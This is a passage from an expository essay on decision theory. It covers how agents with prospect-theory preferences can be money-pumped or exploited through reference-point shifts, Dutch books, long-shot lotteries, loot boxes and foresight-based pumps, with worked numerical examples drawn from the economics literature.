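The pump still works because mixing also reduces the weight the agent gives to losing the price. A 90% chance of losing gets a weight of 0.775 and a 99% chance gets 0.945, for an average of 0.860. The mixture has a 94.5% chance of losing, which gets a weight of only 0.841.

If the reference point resets after the payment, the pump fails. The agent no longer regards the $85 as a loss it might recover. It sees the ticket as something that can only bring a gain, and it will not sell for less than $148. To complete the pump, the seller would have to buy back for $148 a ticket it sold for $85. The seller would do better to leave the agent with the ticket, because the coin toss pays only about $70 on average. Probability weighting is strong enough here to overcome loss aversion and make the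 agent accept an unfair bet, but the agent's loss is only an expected one.

The two-stage pump works whether or not the reference point moves after the first fee. The two-ticket pump works only if the reference point stays put, so an agent that quickly gets used to what it has paid is safe from it. But adjusting quickly also makes the agent vulnerable to a seller who can influence its reference point.

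### A seller who controls the reference point

Suppose a ticket gives an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the agent's reference point is its wealth without the $100, it sees the ticket as a possible gain and values it at about $37. If the agent already thinks of the $100 as its own, it sees the ticket as an even chance of losing $100. It finds this as bad as a sure loss of about $41, so it values the ticket at about $59.

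An exploiter can use the two descriptions in turn. First he describes the ticket as a chance to win $100 and buys it from the agent for $38. Then he asks the agent to put $58 on the table, adds $42 of his own, and tells the agent that the whole $100 now belongs to it. The agent can either hand back $42 or toss a coin to keep or lose it all. If it accepts this description, it prefers the coin toss, so it holds the same ticket as before and has $20 less. Before the coin is tossed, the exploiter returns to the first description and offers $38 again.

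This is as bad for the agent as the dean's three contracts. No chance event has to occur between trades, so the exploiter can repeat them until the agent runs out of money or notices what is happening. The agent's preferences depend on how the exploiter describes the final payoffs, not on the payoffs themselves. Green's theorems do not cover such an agent, because he assumes that preferences depend only on the distribution of final payoffs.

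The table gives the value of the same ticket at three reference points, first with all the 1992 parameters and then with only one feature of prospect theory at a time. With none of these features, the ticket would be worth $50 at every reference point.

| Features present | Reference point excludes the $100 | Reference point includes $50 of it | Reference point includes all $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
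| All, at the 1992 medians | $37 | $39 | $59 |
| Probability weighting only | $42 | $48 | $55 |
| Curved value function only | $45 | $50 | $55 |
| Loss aversion only | $50 | $36 | $50 |

Every row has a gap that an exploiter could use. Loss aversion has no effect when all the outcomes lie on the same side of the reference point, because it multiplies all their values by the same factor. When the reference point lies between the outcomes, loss aversion alone can lower the value of the ticket by about $14. Loss aversion and a curved value function can't cause a sure loss while the reference point is fixed, but either is enough once it can move, even for an agent that doesn't distort probabilities.

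It is less clear how often an exploiter could do this. Prospect theory does not specify where the reference point lies, so it does not predict whether an agent would accept that the money on the table was its own. An agent that remembered its bank balance and measured every outcome from it would value the ticket the same way in every round, however the exploiter described the trades, and would refuse one of them.

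The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a rule in 2006 that takes the reference point out of the exploiter's hands. In one version of their model, the agent's reference point is the lottery it has chosen, so it compares each outcome with everything else it might have got. Suppose it has a probability p of winning a prize. With probability p(1 − p) it wins and compares this with not winning, and with the same probability it fails to win and compares this with winning. Losses hurt more than equal gains please, so the two comparisons do not cancel out. If the value of money is otherwise linear, the agent values the chance at the prize multiplied by

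> w(p) = p − k · p(1 − p)

where k is zero without loss aversion and increases with it. This is a convex weighting function. As Yang reports, Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Collin Raymond proved the equivalence in general: in this version of the model, an agent is loss-averse exactly when the corresponding weighting function is convex.

A seller therefore cannot impose a sure loss on such an agent if the agent starts with a sure sum. If the agent already holds a risk, loss aversion can make it exploitable, as probability weighting did before. With k = 0.5 in the two-stage example, the agent initially values the $3,000 plan at 0.156 × 3,000 = $469 and the $4,000 plan at 0.12 × 4,000 = $480, so it prefers to gamble. At the second stage, it values the gamble at 0.72 × 4,000 = $2,880 and takes the $3,000. A seller could charge up to about $11 for the first swap and about $120 for the second, although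 this agent does not misjudge probabilities.

### Several bets at once

All these pumps depend on a change between trades, either in what the agent knows or in its reference point. A seller can also offer several bets on the same event and let the agent judge each separately. Diecidue and Wakker's *Dutch books* (2002) shows which combinations of bets can then produce a sure loss.

They define a "book" as a set of pairs of bets where the agent likes the first bet in each pair at least as much as the second, but taking all the first bets instead of all the second ones leaves it with less money whatever happens. They assume that the agent values money linearly, which is reasonable for small stakes, and that it can name a fair price for every bet. An agent that ranks all bets consistently then avoids every book if and only if it maximises expected value under some set of probabilities, which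 may be subjective.

An agent that distorts probabilities does not do this, so some book exists against it. Diecidue and Wakker show that the seller can build one only by combining bets that offset each other. Two bets are comonotonic if no change in the outcome of the event makes one pay more and the other pay less. Diecidue and Wakker's Theorem 6 shows that a book made entirely of comonotonic bets is impossible if and only if the agent's preferences follow a rank-dependent model with linear value. The weights in this model may come from distorted probabilities or reflect uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

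A rank-dependent agent gives an outcome a weight that depends on its rank within the bet. If several bets rank the outcomes in the same order, each outcome has the same weight in all of them. The agent then values the bets as if those weights were ordinary probabilities, and the value of the whole is the sum of the values of the parts. Suppose that one ticket pays $20 if a coin lands heads and another pays $50 if it lands heads. With linear value and the 1992 weight for an even chance, 0.4206, the tickets are worth $8.41 and $21.03. Together they pay $70 on heads, which is worth $29.44, the sum of their separate values, so a seller gains nothing by splitting or combining them.

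Now suppose the second ticket pays $20 if the coin lands tails. It is also worth $8.41 to the agent, who will sell the two tickets separately for a total of about $16.83. But anyone who holds both receives $20 for certain. The agent loses $3.17 because each ticket's winning outcome gets a weight of only 0.42, so the two weights add up to 0.84 instead of 1.

When the weights add up to more than 1, the seller should sell bets instead of buying them. Diecidue and Wakker's example is a roulette wheel with the numbers 0 to 36. A $1 bet on a single number wins $35 if the number comes up and loses $1 otherwise. A gambler with linear value accepts if he gives the number a weight above 1 in 36. The 1992 curve gives a probability of 1 in 37 a weight of 0.095, more than three times that threshold. If the gambler judges each number separately, he will bet on all 37 and lose exactly $1 on every spin.

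Their third example involves unknown probabilities. One urn contains red and black balls in equal numbers, and another contains them in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whether they are betting on red or on black, even if the unknown urn pays slightly more, say $1.01 instead of $1. Someone who chooses the known urn for both colors holds two bets that together pay exactly $1. The two bets they turned down would together have paid $1.01 for certain.

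*Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (Principi, Wakker and Wang, 2023) shows that an agent must maximise expected value if it ranks bets consistently, prefers more money to less, has a certainty equivalent for every bet, and values every hedge (a pair of bets that move in opposite directions) at the sum of its parts. A seller looking for a weakness in an agent with linear value therefore only has to examine hedges, because an agent that prices all of them correctly also prices every other bet correctly.

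What a book proves about the agent is less clear. Diecidue and Wakker deliberately left out the seller and the order of the trades, and they describe a book as an internal inconsistency, not as a sure path to ruin. They also point out that the result depends mostly on the assumption that a bet the agent already holds does not affect its preference between two others. An expected-utility maximiser with a curved utility function violates this assumption too. At high enough stakes, it might sell either of the two coin tickets, considered alone, for less than half of the combined prize. Diecidue and Wakker think an agent can reasonably be open to a book when bets offset each other, because such bets are worth more together than separately.

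An agent that takes account of what it already holds would not sell both coin tickets cheaply. It would see that selling one turns the other from half of a sure $20 into a gamble, and it would price the first sale accordingly. The roulette player can protect himself in the same way. With loss aversion and all the other 1992 medians, a single $1 bet scores 2.18 for the chance of winning and −2.02 for the chance of losing, so he narrowly accepts it. If he then considers betting on a second number, he compares the bet he holds with a 2-in-37 chance of winning $34 and a 35-in-37 chance of losing $2. That scores 3.05 − 3.49, which is below zero, so he stops after one bet.

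## How much can a seller take when the loss need not be certain?

The roulette player who bets on one number and stops avoids a sure loss, but his bet still costs him about 2.7 cents per dollar on average. A seller willing to pay out a prize sometimes can sell the agent a single overpriced long shot. It does not need to combine offsetting bets or wait for the agent's plans to reverse. *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences* (Azevedo and Gottlieb, 2012) shows that the average profit from such a sale has no upper limit.

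### One ticket at any price

Suppose a seller charges $1,000 for a ticket that has a small chance p of winning a prize. The seller is risk-neutral, which means that it cares only about its average profit. The buyer has the 1992 median parameters and measures outcomes from its current wealth, so it sees a large chance of losing $1,000 and a small chance of a gain. It is just willing to buy when the two balance:

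> w⁺(p) × (net gain)^0.88 = 2.25 × w⁻(1 − p) × (price)^0.88

When p is very small, w⁻(1 − p) is almost 1 and w⁺(p) is almost p^0.61. Solving for the gain then gives

> net gain ≈ 2.51 × price / p^0.693
>
> average payout ≈ p × net gain ≈ 2.51 × price × p^0.307

The exponent 0.693 is 0.61 divided by 0.88. Because it is below 1, the prize needed to tempt the buyer grows more slowly than the chance of winning falls. If the seller makes the chance ten times smaller, the prize has to be only about five times larger, and the average payout halves. The full formula gives these figures for a $1,000 ticket:

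| Chance of winning | Prize needed | Average payout | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $64,300 | $643 | $357 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $307,000 | $307 | $693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.50 million | $150 | $850 |
| 1 in 1 million | $36.3 million | $36 | $964 |
| 1 in 1 billion | $4.35 billion | $4 | $996 |

The buyer will pay $1,000 for a one-in-a-million chance of winning about $36 million, which pays $36 on average. The seller makes a profit on average whenever the chance of winning is below about 3.8%.

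The profit on a $1,000 ticket cannot exceed $1,000, but the seller can raise the price. With power functions, multiplying the price and the prize by the same factor doesn't change the buyer's choice. The same buyer would therefore pay $1 million for a one-in-a-million chance of about $36 billion, and the seller's average profit would be about $964,000.

Azevedo and Gottlieb point out that this is a problem for standard economic models, because whatever lottery the two sides agree on, there is another that both prefer. In the table, a seller who moves from the one-in-a-million ticket to the one-in-a-billion ticket earns $32 more, while the buyer is no worse off by its own ranking. The seller could then spend part of the $32 on a larger prize, leaving both better off. A monopolist therefore has no best contract to offer, and competing sellers never reach an equilibrium.

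### What the result depends on

The scheme works at the 1992 medians because the exponent of the value function, 0.88, is larger than the weighting parameter for gains, 0.61. If the exponent were smaller, the average payout would rise as the chance shrank. Akiyama, Obara and Kawase report in *Optimal design of lottery with cumulative prospect theory* (2022) that Azevedo and Gottlieb also obtain infinite profits when the exponent is smaller than the weighting parameter for losses. In that case, the seller offers a small benefit with a tiny chance of an enormous loss. An agent with the 1992 medians would refuse, because the exponent is larger than the weighting parameter for losses, 0.69.

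Akiyama and colleagues studied a seller who issues a fixed number of tickets, each equally likely to win any of the prizes, so the seller cannot make the chance of winning arbitrarily small. If the value function has the same exponent for gains and losses, the seller's best profit is either zero or infinite. If the exponent for gains is smaller, which they say surveys have found in many countries, the best profit is finite. The most profitable lottery then has a few steeply rising top prizes, a group of equal prizes worth more than the ticket price, and many tickets that win nothing. The fixed number of tickets matters because a seller who could choose any probability could bring the average payout close to zero at any price, provided the exponent for gains exceeds the weighting parameter.

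The value function must also rise without limit. If it has a maximum, a small enough chance of winning cannot justify the ticket price, however large the prize. *Loss Aversion and Ruinous Optimal Wagers in Cumulative Prospect Theory* favours exponential value functions, which level off, partly because of what power functions imply about wagering.

But an exponential value function usually levels off for losses too, which lets the seller use the other scheme. Suppose a gain of x dollars is worth 1 − e^(−x/1000) and an equal loss counts 2.25 times as much. No loss can then have a value below −2.25. With the 1992 weights, this agent would accept 17 cents to take on a one-in-a-million chance of losing any sum, however large. To be safe from both schemes, an agent needs a value function that is bounded for gains and keeps falling fast enough for losses.

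In practice, the first limits on the seller are the buyer's wealth and the buyer's belief that the seller can pay the prize. A seller of the one-in-a-million tickets would need many buyers, because selling only one ticket would leave a small chance of owing $36 million. With a million buyers, the seller would take in $1 billion and pay out about $36 million on average.

### The small bet an agent always wants

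An agent may also lose money in a game that nobody designed to exploit it. Ebert and Strack asked under what conditions an agent can always find an attractive small bet, whatever its wealth.

Consider a fair bet that wins (1 − p) dollars with probability p and otherwise loses p dollars, with both amounts scaled down until they are tiny. Over such a small range, most value functions are almost straight on either side of the agent's current wealth. If that wealth is the reference point, a lost dollar counts λ times as much as a won dollar, where λ is the degree of loss aversion. The agent wants the bet if

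> w⁺(p) × (1 − p) > λ × w⁻(1 − p) × p

The agent therefore has to overweight the chance of winning by enough to overcome its loss aversion. When the agent's wealth is above or below the reference point, the whole bet consists of gains or of losses, and the formula changes. Ebert and Strack cover every case by requiring that some probability p satisfies both

> w⁺(p) > λp / (1 − p + λp)
>
> w⁻(1 − p) < (1 − p) / (1 − p + λp)

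Dividing the first inequality by the second gives the condition at the reference point. Both inequalities hold for some small p if the weighting curve for gains is steeper than λ near zero and the curve for losses is steeper than λ near one. The 1992 curves and the other common ones meet these requirements for all their parameter values.

The bets need not be very extreme. Ebert and Strack report that with the 1992 weighting function and loss aversion of 2.25, the winning chance can be as high as 7.2%. With the separate median parameters for gains and losses, the limit is about 8.4%.

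Since the agent strictly prefers some fair bets to no bet, it will also accept slightly unfair ones. For example, if its value function is linear on each side of the reference point, it will risk $5 for a 5% chance of winning $73. A fair bet would pay $95, so the agent loses $1.10 on average.

The straight-line approximation fails for power value functions because they are infinitely steep at the reference point. Ebert and Strack treat them separately and obtain similar results. A power function has the same shape at every scale, so an agent at its reference point that likes a small bet also likes the same bet a million times larger. With the 1992 median parameters, such an agent accepts fair bets with winning chances up to 3.8%, the figure found for the seller's ticket.

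### Why the naive gambler never stops

Ebert and Strack then put the agent in a game where its wealth moves up and down continuously, as a share price does, possibly with a downward trend. The agent can leave at any time. A naive agent stays whenever it can think of a plan it likes better than leaving now.

The agent can always find a plan that looks better than leaving. Suppose there is no trend and it plans to leave if it loses $5 or wins $95. It has a 5% chance of reaching the upper limit first, so the plan is a skewed bet of the kind it likes. When it reaches either limit, it is free to choose again, and a new plan with new limits now looks better than leaving. A downward trend makes each plan slightly unfair, but over short enough distances the random movements matter much more than the trend, so some plan remains attractive.

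By Ebert and Strack's Theorem 2, the naive agent never stops, however steep the downward trend. The theorem holds wherever the reference point lies, even if that point moves, as long as the agent treats it as fixed when deciding. If the trend is downward and the game ends only when the agent has no money left, the agent goes bankrupt with probability one, even though no seller studies its preferences or designs trades to fit them.

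The same reasoning applies to an agent that could make a profit today by exercising an option on an asset whose price tends to fall. The agent always prefers to wait a little longer, never exercises the option, and gets nothing.

Barberis's gambler does stop, because his casino offers only five even bets. With few rounds left, he can no longer combine the remaining bets into a skewed one. Ebert and Strack changed the chance of winning each round from one half to 1 in 37, the chance of hitting a single number in French roulette. A naive agent with the 1992 preferences then never chooses to stop, whether or not the game has a last round.

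The roulette player narrowly accepts his first $1 bet, and he prefers later ones to leaving. If he is $10 down, another spin scores −15.0 and leaving scores −17.1. If he is $35 up, the scores are 24.2 and 22.8. Someone who brings $100 and keeps betting $1 will lose it all after 3,700 spins on average.

The theorem fails when agents cannot find small, skewed bets. Ebert and Strack give the examples of blackjack with $10,000 hands, where the chance of winning is close to one half, and expensive investments that cannot be divided. Bets at even odds are enough for the theorem to hold if the gambler can vary his stakes and play indefinitely, since he can then combine several rounds into a skewed bet. The theorem also does not cover agents whose loss aversion outweighs their probability weighting, or agents that foresee their own behaviour and so may never start gambling.

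Ebert and Strack think it is unrealistic to predict that people will never stop gambling, and they allow that a pure prospect-theory model may be a "straw man" at very small probabilities. This is a reason to doubt that people have exactly these preferences, but it would not help an agent that did have them.

### Sellers who may not use every lottery

These results are a problem for economists and computer scientists who study how to sell goods, because a theory of the most profitable sale is useless if the maximum profit is always infinite. *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*, by Liu, Miller and Psomas, begins by reproducing the problem for a buyer who values money linearly and uses one weighting function for all outcomes. With the 1992 curve for gains, this buyer will accept a bet that wins $100 with a 1% chance and otherwise loses $5.85. The buyer loses $4.79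 on average, and the seller can multiply the stakes by any number. To turn this into a sale, the seller gives its goods away to anyone who takes the bet.

A seller can take about the full value of the goods even after promising that no buyer will pay more than they are worth. In Liu and colleagues' multi-round version, the buyer first states what an item is worth to it. The seller then offers a long series of small unfair bets, stops once the buyer has lost about the stated value, and hands over the item. The buyer states its value truthfully because it expects to come out ahead on the bets.

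Liu and colleagues respond by restricting what sellers can offer. Suppose the seller must charge a fixed price for a random selection of goods, and that of any two possible selections, one contains the other. The seller then earns no more from a buyer with distorted weights than from a risk-neutral one. If the seller instead delivers a fixed set of goods for a random payment, but can never pay the buyer, it can still overcharge an optimistic buyer, though the overcharge is limited if the weighting curve meets a mild restriction. In three of the four classes of sale they study, a seller can ignore the buyer's weighting curve and still earn a guaranteed fraction of the maximum revenue by choosing the better of pricing each item separately and selling everything as one bundle.

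*Revenue Maximization with an Uncertainty-Averse Buyer* (2017) instead restricts the buyer to agents that undervalue random outcomes. If this comes from a convex weighting curve, the agent never gives a chance of winning more weight than its probability, so the long-shot ticket has no appeal. Convex weighting for gains also protects an agent with a sure sum from Green's pump.

Gan's *Gacha Game* (2022) applies the same kind of analysis to loot boxes, which are paid random draws for items in video games. The seller sets the odds and prices but can never pay the buyer. The buyer counts the price as a loss, so with the 1992 estimate of loss aversion, an item worth $100 sells for only about $44 at a fixed price.

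Against a naive buyer, the seller does best by offering boxes that all have the same chance of containing the item. The buyer always believes that the next box will be its last. With the 1992 curve, it would pay up to $2.46 for a box with a 1% chance. It needs 100 boxes on average, so it spends about $246 on the $100 item. By the same arithmetic, boxes with a 0.1% chance would bring in about $642, if the seller could get the buyer to open a thousand of them.

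A seller earns much less from a buyer that foresees its own behaviour. Gan calculates that, with a weighting parameter of 0.65, selling at constant odds earns only 84% of what a fixed price would. The best scheme, which lets the buyer purchase the item at full price after a run of failures, earns 24% more than a fixed price. Many games now have something similar. Gan's example is Genshin Impact, which charged $2 for a box with a 0.6% chance of containing the desired item and guaranteed the item after 90 boxes. Even if the buyer could bind itself to a payment plan in advance, the seller would earn only about 25% more than with a fixed price.

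These limits disappear if players can sell what they win, because a valuable item then works like a cash prize. According to Gan, the Netherlands Gaming Authority found in 2018 that four of the ten games it examined broke gambling law because players could trade the prizes outside the game.

Hinnosaar (2016), in *On the impossibility of protecting risk-takers*, argues that banning lotteries would not be enough to protect some buyers. He describes an auction with no random device in which the highest bidder wins, paying nothing if the second-highest bid is low enough and a very large sum T otherwise. Each bidder therefore faces a gamble that depends on the others' bids. If buyers barely notice the difference between one huge loss and an even larger one, the seller can increase its average revenue without limit by raising T. Profit then depends much more on buyers' budgets than on the value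 of the goods. A legal maximum on payments would work, but the regulator would have to know what the goods are worth to set it.

Hinnosaar writes that essentially all the prospect-theory models in the literature meet his condition, but the 1992 median parameters do not. A buyer with those parameters finds a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million almost four times as bad as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1,000, although both cost $1 on average, so raising T would drive this buyer away.

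### Whether an expected loss counts as exploitation

Azevedo and Gottlieb's scheme is not a Dutch book, although they list "Dutch books" among their keywords. The buyer makes a single purchase and does not reverse any plan. If its reference point moves after it has paid, it values the $1,000 ticket at about $2,500 and would refuse to sell it back for $1,000. The buyer has what it wants until the draw, which has a small chance of making it very rich.

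A defender of the buyer can therefore say that it has an expensive taste for long shots. That defence fails for the two-stage pump, where anyone who prefers more money to less must agree that refusing the trades would have been better. When the loss is not certain, that judgment depends on how much weight one thinks the long shot deserves, which is what the buyer and its critics disagree about.

Expected-utility maximisers can also have this taste. Hinnosaar's main theorem shows that a seller can make unlimited profits from them whenever additional losses matter less and less to them as their losses grow. So an unlimited expected loss doesn't show that an agent violates independence.

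The defence is weaker when the buyer keeps buying. The agent that is just willing to pay $1,000 for the one-in-a-million ticket would refuse two such tickets for $2,000, because the second ticket doubles the loss but raises the weight of winning by only about half. Yet once the first ticket has lost, the agent will buy another, whether its reference point has moved to its new wealth or stayed where it was. A seller who offers the tickets one after another can keep selling until the agent's money runs out, even though the agent would have refused the whole series at the start.

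The same is true of Ebert and Strack's gambler. He cannot say that he likes long shots and has paid for one, because he always planned to leave after a small loss. An expected-utility maximiser may also gamble on bad terms, but it keeps to its plan. Ebert and Strack show that it also stops if the downward trend is steep enough and the random movements are small enough, even if it loves risk as much as any power or exponential utility function allows.

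The gambler's loss still differs from a sure loss, because his ruin is certain only if he can play for as long as he likes and makes the same mistake about himself every time he plans.

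## Does foresight protect the agent?

Ebert and Strack's gambler goes bankrupt because he never learns to predict his own behaviour. A sophisticated agent does predict his own behaviour, and so avoids the pumps described so far. But a seller who expects this foresight can arrange the offers differently and still impose a sure loss.

### Working backwards

The usual model of foresight is backward induction. The agent starts with the last choice it could face, works out what it would then prefer, and treats that choice as settled. It then moves to the choice before, compares what each option would lead to given that later choice, and continues until it reaches the present.

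In the two-stage example, the agent's last choice is whether to accept the seller's offer of $2,300 for the gamble at the second stage. The agent knows that it will accept, because it will then value the gamble at about $2,270. If it pays $50 for the $4,000 plan, it will therefore have a 25% chance of ending $2,250 up and a 75% chance of ending $50 down, rather than a 20% chance of $4,000. If it refuses, it keeps its 25% chance of $3,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Refusing is better in either case, so the agent refuses and the seller earns nothing.

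The two-ticket pump fails in the same way. An agent that is about to receive $185 sees that it would sell either ticket for $148 after the coin toss, so it keeps the $185.

### Paying to remove a later offer

Suppose instead that the agent already holds the $4,000 plan, and someone announces that they will offer $3,000 for the gamble if the game reaches its second stage. The agent knows it will accept, so its plan amounts to a 25% chance of $3,000. It now values that at $737, compared with $868 for the plan it wanted. The offer has made the agent worse off by its own current valuation, even though the agent is free to decline it.

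The agent will pay up to about $50 to have the offer withdrawn. The calculation is the same as for the first swap in the simple pump, with the fee counted as a possible loss.

| What happens | Chance | Pays $50 to remove the offer | Doesn't pay, accepts the offer | Doesn't pay, declines the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game ends at the first stage | 75% | −$50 | $0 | $0 |
| Second stage, gamble would win | 20% | $3,950 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
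| Second stage, gamble would lose | 5% | −$50 | $3,000 | $0 |

The agent pays $50 and keeps its plan. It could have kept the same plan for free by doing nothing now and declining the offer later, so it ends up $50 poorer than it needed to be in every row. It takes this sure loss even though it knew the whole sequence of offers from the start.

A naive agent would avoid a certain loss. It would expect to decline the $3,000 and so see no reason to pay for protection, but it would accept the $3,000 when the time came. Although it would end up with the plan it liked less, it would do better in one of the three rows than if it had kept the gamble.

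The fee depends on how bad the coming offer is. If the seller will offer only slightly more than $2,270, the agent will accept at the second stage, but it now finds that prospect much worse and would pay up to about $135 to prevent it. It would pay nothing to prevent an offer below $2,270, because it would decline that offer.

The seller doesn't have to bluff, because buying the gamble is profitable. The gamble pays $3,200 on average, so buying it for $3,000 earns the seller an average of $200 whenever the game reaches the second stage, or $50 per game. The most the agent would pay to be left alone is also $50, but the seller would receive that fee with certainty. At a price of about $2,270, the seller would prefer that the agent not pay, since buying the gamble would earn about $232 per game on average.

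If the seller made a second threat that the agent did not expect, the agent would pay about another $50, whether or not its reference point had moved. But a seller who relies on surprise knows something the agent doesn't, and *Money-Pump Arguments* excludes such cases. If the seller announces all the threats in advance, the agent compares the total it would have to pay with what it would gain, and again pays at most about $50 in total.

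### Gustafsson's pump for independence

The example is a case of Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump, which works against anyone who strictly prefers A to B but strictly prefers a mixture of B and C to the same mixture of A and C. Here A is the sure $3,000, B is the 80% chance of $4,000, and C is nothing. The agent starts with the mixture of B and C and can pay a small fee to keep it and receive no further offers. If it doesn't pay and the mixture yields B, it can then swap B for A.

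The argument works only if the agent would pay at least a small amount for a lottery it strictly prefers. Prospect theory with a fixed reference point guarantees this, since the value of a lottery falls smoothly as the fee rises. The argument also relies on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the assumption that the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. This rules out an agent that declines the $3,000 because it had planned to, or because it has already survived a 75% risk. To conclude from the loss that the agent is irrational, Gustafsson also assumes that a rational agent never pays for what it could have kept by refusing to trade, and that preferences are irrational if they would force such a payment in some possible situation.

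One could reply that the agent gets something for its $50. It cannot make its later self decline the $3,000, so the free option in the last column of the table is not really available to it. Gustafsson grants that paying is rational at that moment. He objects to the preferences, because they are why the agent cannot count on itself to decline.

He has another pump, which he built for Allais's choices, that leaves less room for this reply. It can be run on the agent with the 1992 median parameters. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two contracts the agent gets:

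- Heads: a 25% chance of $3,000, and otherwise nothing.
- Tails: a 75% chance of $3,000, and otherwise an 80% chance of $4,000.

After the toss, the seller will offer a trade for $40. If the coin lands heads, the agent can swap its contract for the $4,000 plan, and it would pay up to $50 to do so. If the coin lands tails, it can swap its contract for a sure $3,000, which leaves $2,960 after the fee. It will accept because it values the tails contract at only about $2,555.

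The agent will therefore trade in either case. But before the toss, it has a 50% chance of $3,000, a 10% chance of $4,000 and a 40% chance of nothing, and the two trades together leave those chances unchanged and cost it $40. The agent can see this in advance, so it will pay any sum below $40 now if the seller agrees not to offer the trades. If the seller asks for $39, the agent loses only $1 less than it would without foresight.

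In the earlier pump, the agent's present self paid to prevent a swap it disliked. Here the swaps would change its prospects only by the fees, yet it still cannot avoid paying. The only extra assumption, which prospect theory satisfies, is that the agent prefers one lottery to another if the two have the same probabilities but every payoff in the second is smaller.

### Paying not to find out

An agent may also want to avoid information. Suppose the agent holds a sealed envelope that is equally likely to contain either ticket from the two-ticket example. Someone will offer it $170 for the envelope before the prize draw. If the agent doesn't know which ticket it has, it values the envelope at $185 and declines. If it looks inside, it will value the ticket at $148, whichever one it is, and sell.

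Looking is therefore equivalent to accepting $170 now, and the agent would rather have the envelope. If a seller threatens to announce which ticket is inside and then make the offer, the agent will pay about $4 to stop both. Its limit is far below the $15 difference between $185 and $170, because it is almost certain to win nothing and so counts the fee as a very likely loss. It could have kept the envelope for free by listening to the announcement and declining the $170.

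Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, showed that anyone who violates independence will sometimes refuse information in this way. In his argument, an agent chooses between two mixtures that differ only in what it gets if some event occurs, and it may first find out for free whether the event has occurred. If it learns that the event has occurred, it will choose the option it prefers when the event is certain. If it chooses without finding out, it will take the mixture it prefers now. When independence fails, these choices differ, and the agent prefers not to know. In the two-stage example, the agent would rather choose between $3,000 and the gamble before it learns whether the game will reach the second stage.

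It was already well known that an expected-utility maximiser never loses by receiving free information, because it can always ignore the information. Wakker concludes that, conversely, an agent that never declines free information must satisfy independence, provided that it can compare all lotteries and its preferences are transitive and continuous. He thinks a theory of rational choice should require agents to be willing to accept free information.

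One objection is that people may refuse to learn something because they fear it, want to avoid responsibility or find it tiring to think about. Wakker replies that a model should include such motives as features of the outcomes, and he assumes that the information changes only the probabilities. A referee suggested that the argument tacitly assumes that agents stick to their plans, which would make it circular because that assumption is close to independence. Wakker answers that the agent only foresees its later choice. It may wish it could choose differently, but it cannot commit to a choice now. He admits that a reader may still suspect circularity, since a defender of independence can blame any violation on the information having changed something besides the probabilities. In that case, he says, the paper is better read as a proposal about how to set up decision theory than as a proof.

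Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, noted that the argument applies to settings where a mixture of two lotteries is the lottery one gets by multiplying out the probabilities. Some agents do not treat lotteries this way. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, cites experimental evidence that people are more averse to a risk when they see it resolve gradually, and models an agent that prefers to learn everything at once. Such an agent values a staged lottery by working backwards from the end and replacing each later lottery with its certainty equivalent.

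If the agent with the 1992 medians worked like this, neither example would produce a reversal. A coin toss between two tickets worth $148 each would be worth $148, so the agent would never want the envelope more than the tickets inside it. In the two-stage game, it would treat the plan to gamble as a 25% chance of $2,270, worth about $558, so it would plan from the start to take the $3,000. But the agent would care how a lottery unfolds. It would value a 20% chance of $4,000 at $868 if the lottery had one draw and at $558 if it had two, so it would pay up to about $135 to merge the two draws into one with the same odds. Whether a seller who charged for this would be exploiting the agent depends on whether waiting through two draws really makes the agent worse off.

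### What the agent must believe about itself

Backward induction has critics, and some money pumps rely on a version of it that is hard to defend. One example is the pump in Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight*, which targets circular preferences, like those of the job candidate who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Foresight protects this candidate from the dean's original scheme. The candidate knows that if it ever holds B, it will pay to get A back. It therefore refuses to swap C for B, because it would end up with A and be $60 poorer, and it prefers to have C and be $20 poorer. So it pays $20 to trade A for C, which it likes better, and then stops.

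Rabinowicz restores the pump by having the dean repeat any offer the candidate refuses at the next meeting, with three meetings in all. At the last meeting the candidate accepts whatever is on offer, because nothing follows it. At the second, the candidate knows it will trade at the last meeting whether or not it trades now. Refusing would therefore leave it with the contract one step back in the cycle, which it likes less, so it accepts. The same reasoning applies at the first meeting, so the candidate trades all three times and ends with contract A and $60 less. Rabinowicz proves that this works for cycles and pumps of any length, provided that the fees never outweigh the preferences.

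The argument that the candidate should accept the first offer depends on what would happen if it refused. But if refusing is a mistake, a candidate that refused would have evidence that it makes mistakes, and it is not obvious that it should keep trusting itself to choose well. Doubts about what would happen after accepting can also block the pump. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, the candidate expects that if it accepts the first offer, it will make errors that leave it with a worse contract than refusing would. Refusing is then the right choice, and the expected errors are hard to rule out because they would come only after the mistake of accepting.

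The pump that charges for removing an offer avoids this problem because the agent has no further choices after paying. If not paying were rational, the agent could reach the second stage without a mistake, so it would follow its preferences there and take the $3,000. Not paying would then give it the $3,000 plan, which it likes less than the $4,000 plan minus the fee. So not paying is irrational. The argument requires the agent to trust its own later choices only at points it could reach without a mistake.

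Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, extend this reasoning to a much wider class of agents. Their subject is people who would rather bet on known odds than unknown ones. They first show that such people must sometimes expect their preferences to reverse, and then that anyone who expects a reversal is open to a pump. The second step does not depend on where the reversal comes from. All it needs is two options, X and Y, and an event such that the agent

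The agent prefers X to Y now, but will like Y at least as much as X whether it learns that the event has occurred or that it has not.

In the two-ticket example, X is the sealed envelope, Y is $170, and the event is that the envelope contains ticket 1. The agent starts with the envelope and a small charge against it, say $1. It can pay another dollar to keep the envelope and stop there, or it can learn which ticket it has and then choose between $170 and the ticket with its $1 charge. It would take the $170 whichever ticket it had, and it prefers the envelope minus $2 to $170, so it pays the extra dollar. It could have finished with the envelope minus $1 by turning down every offer.

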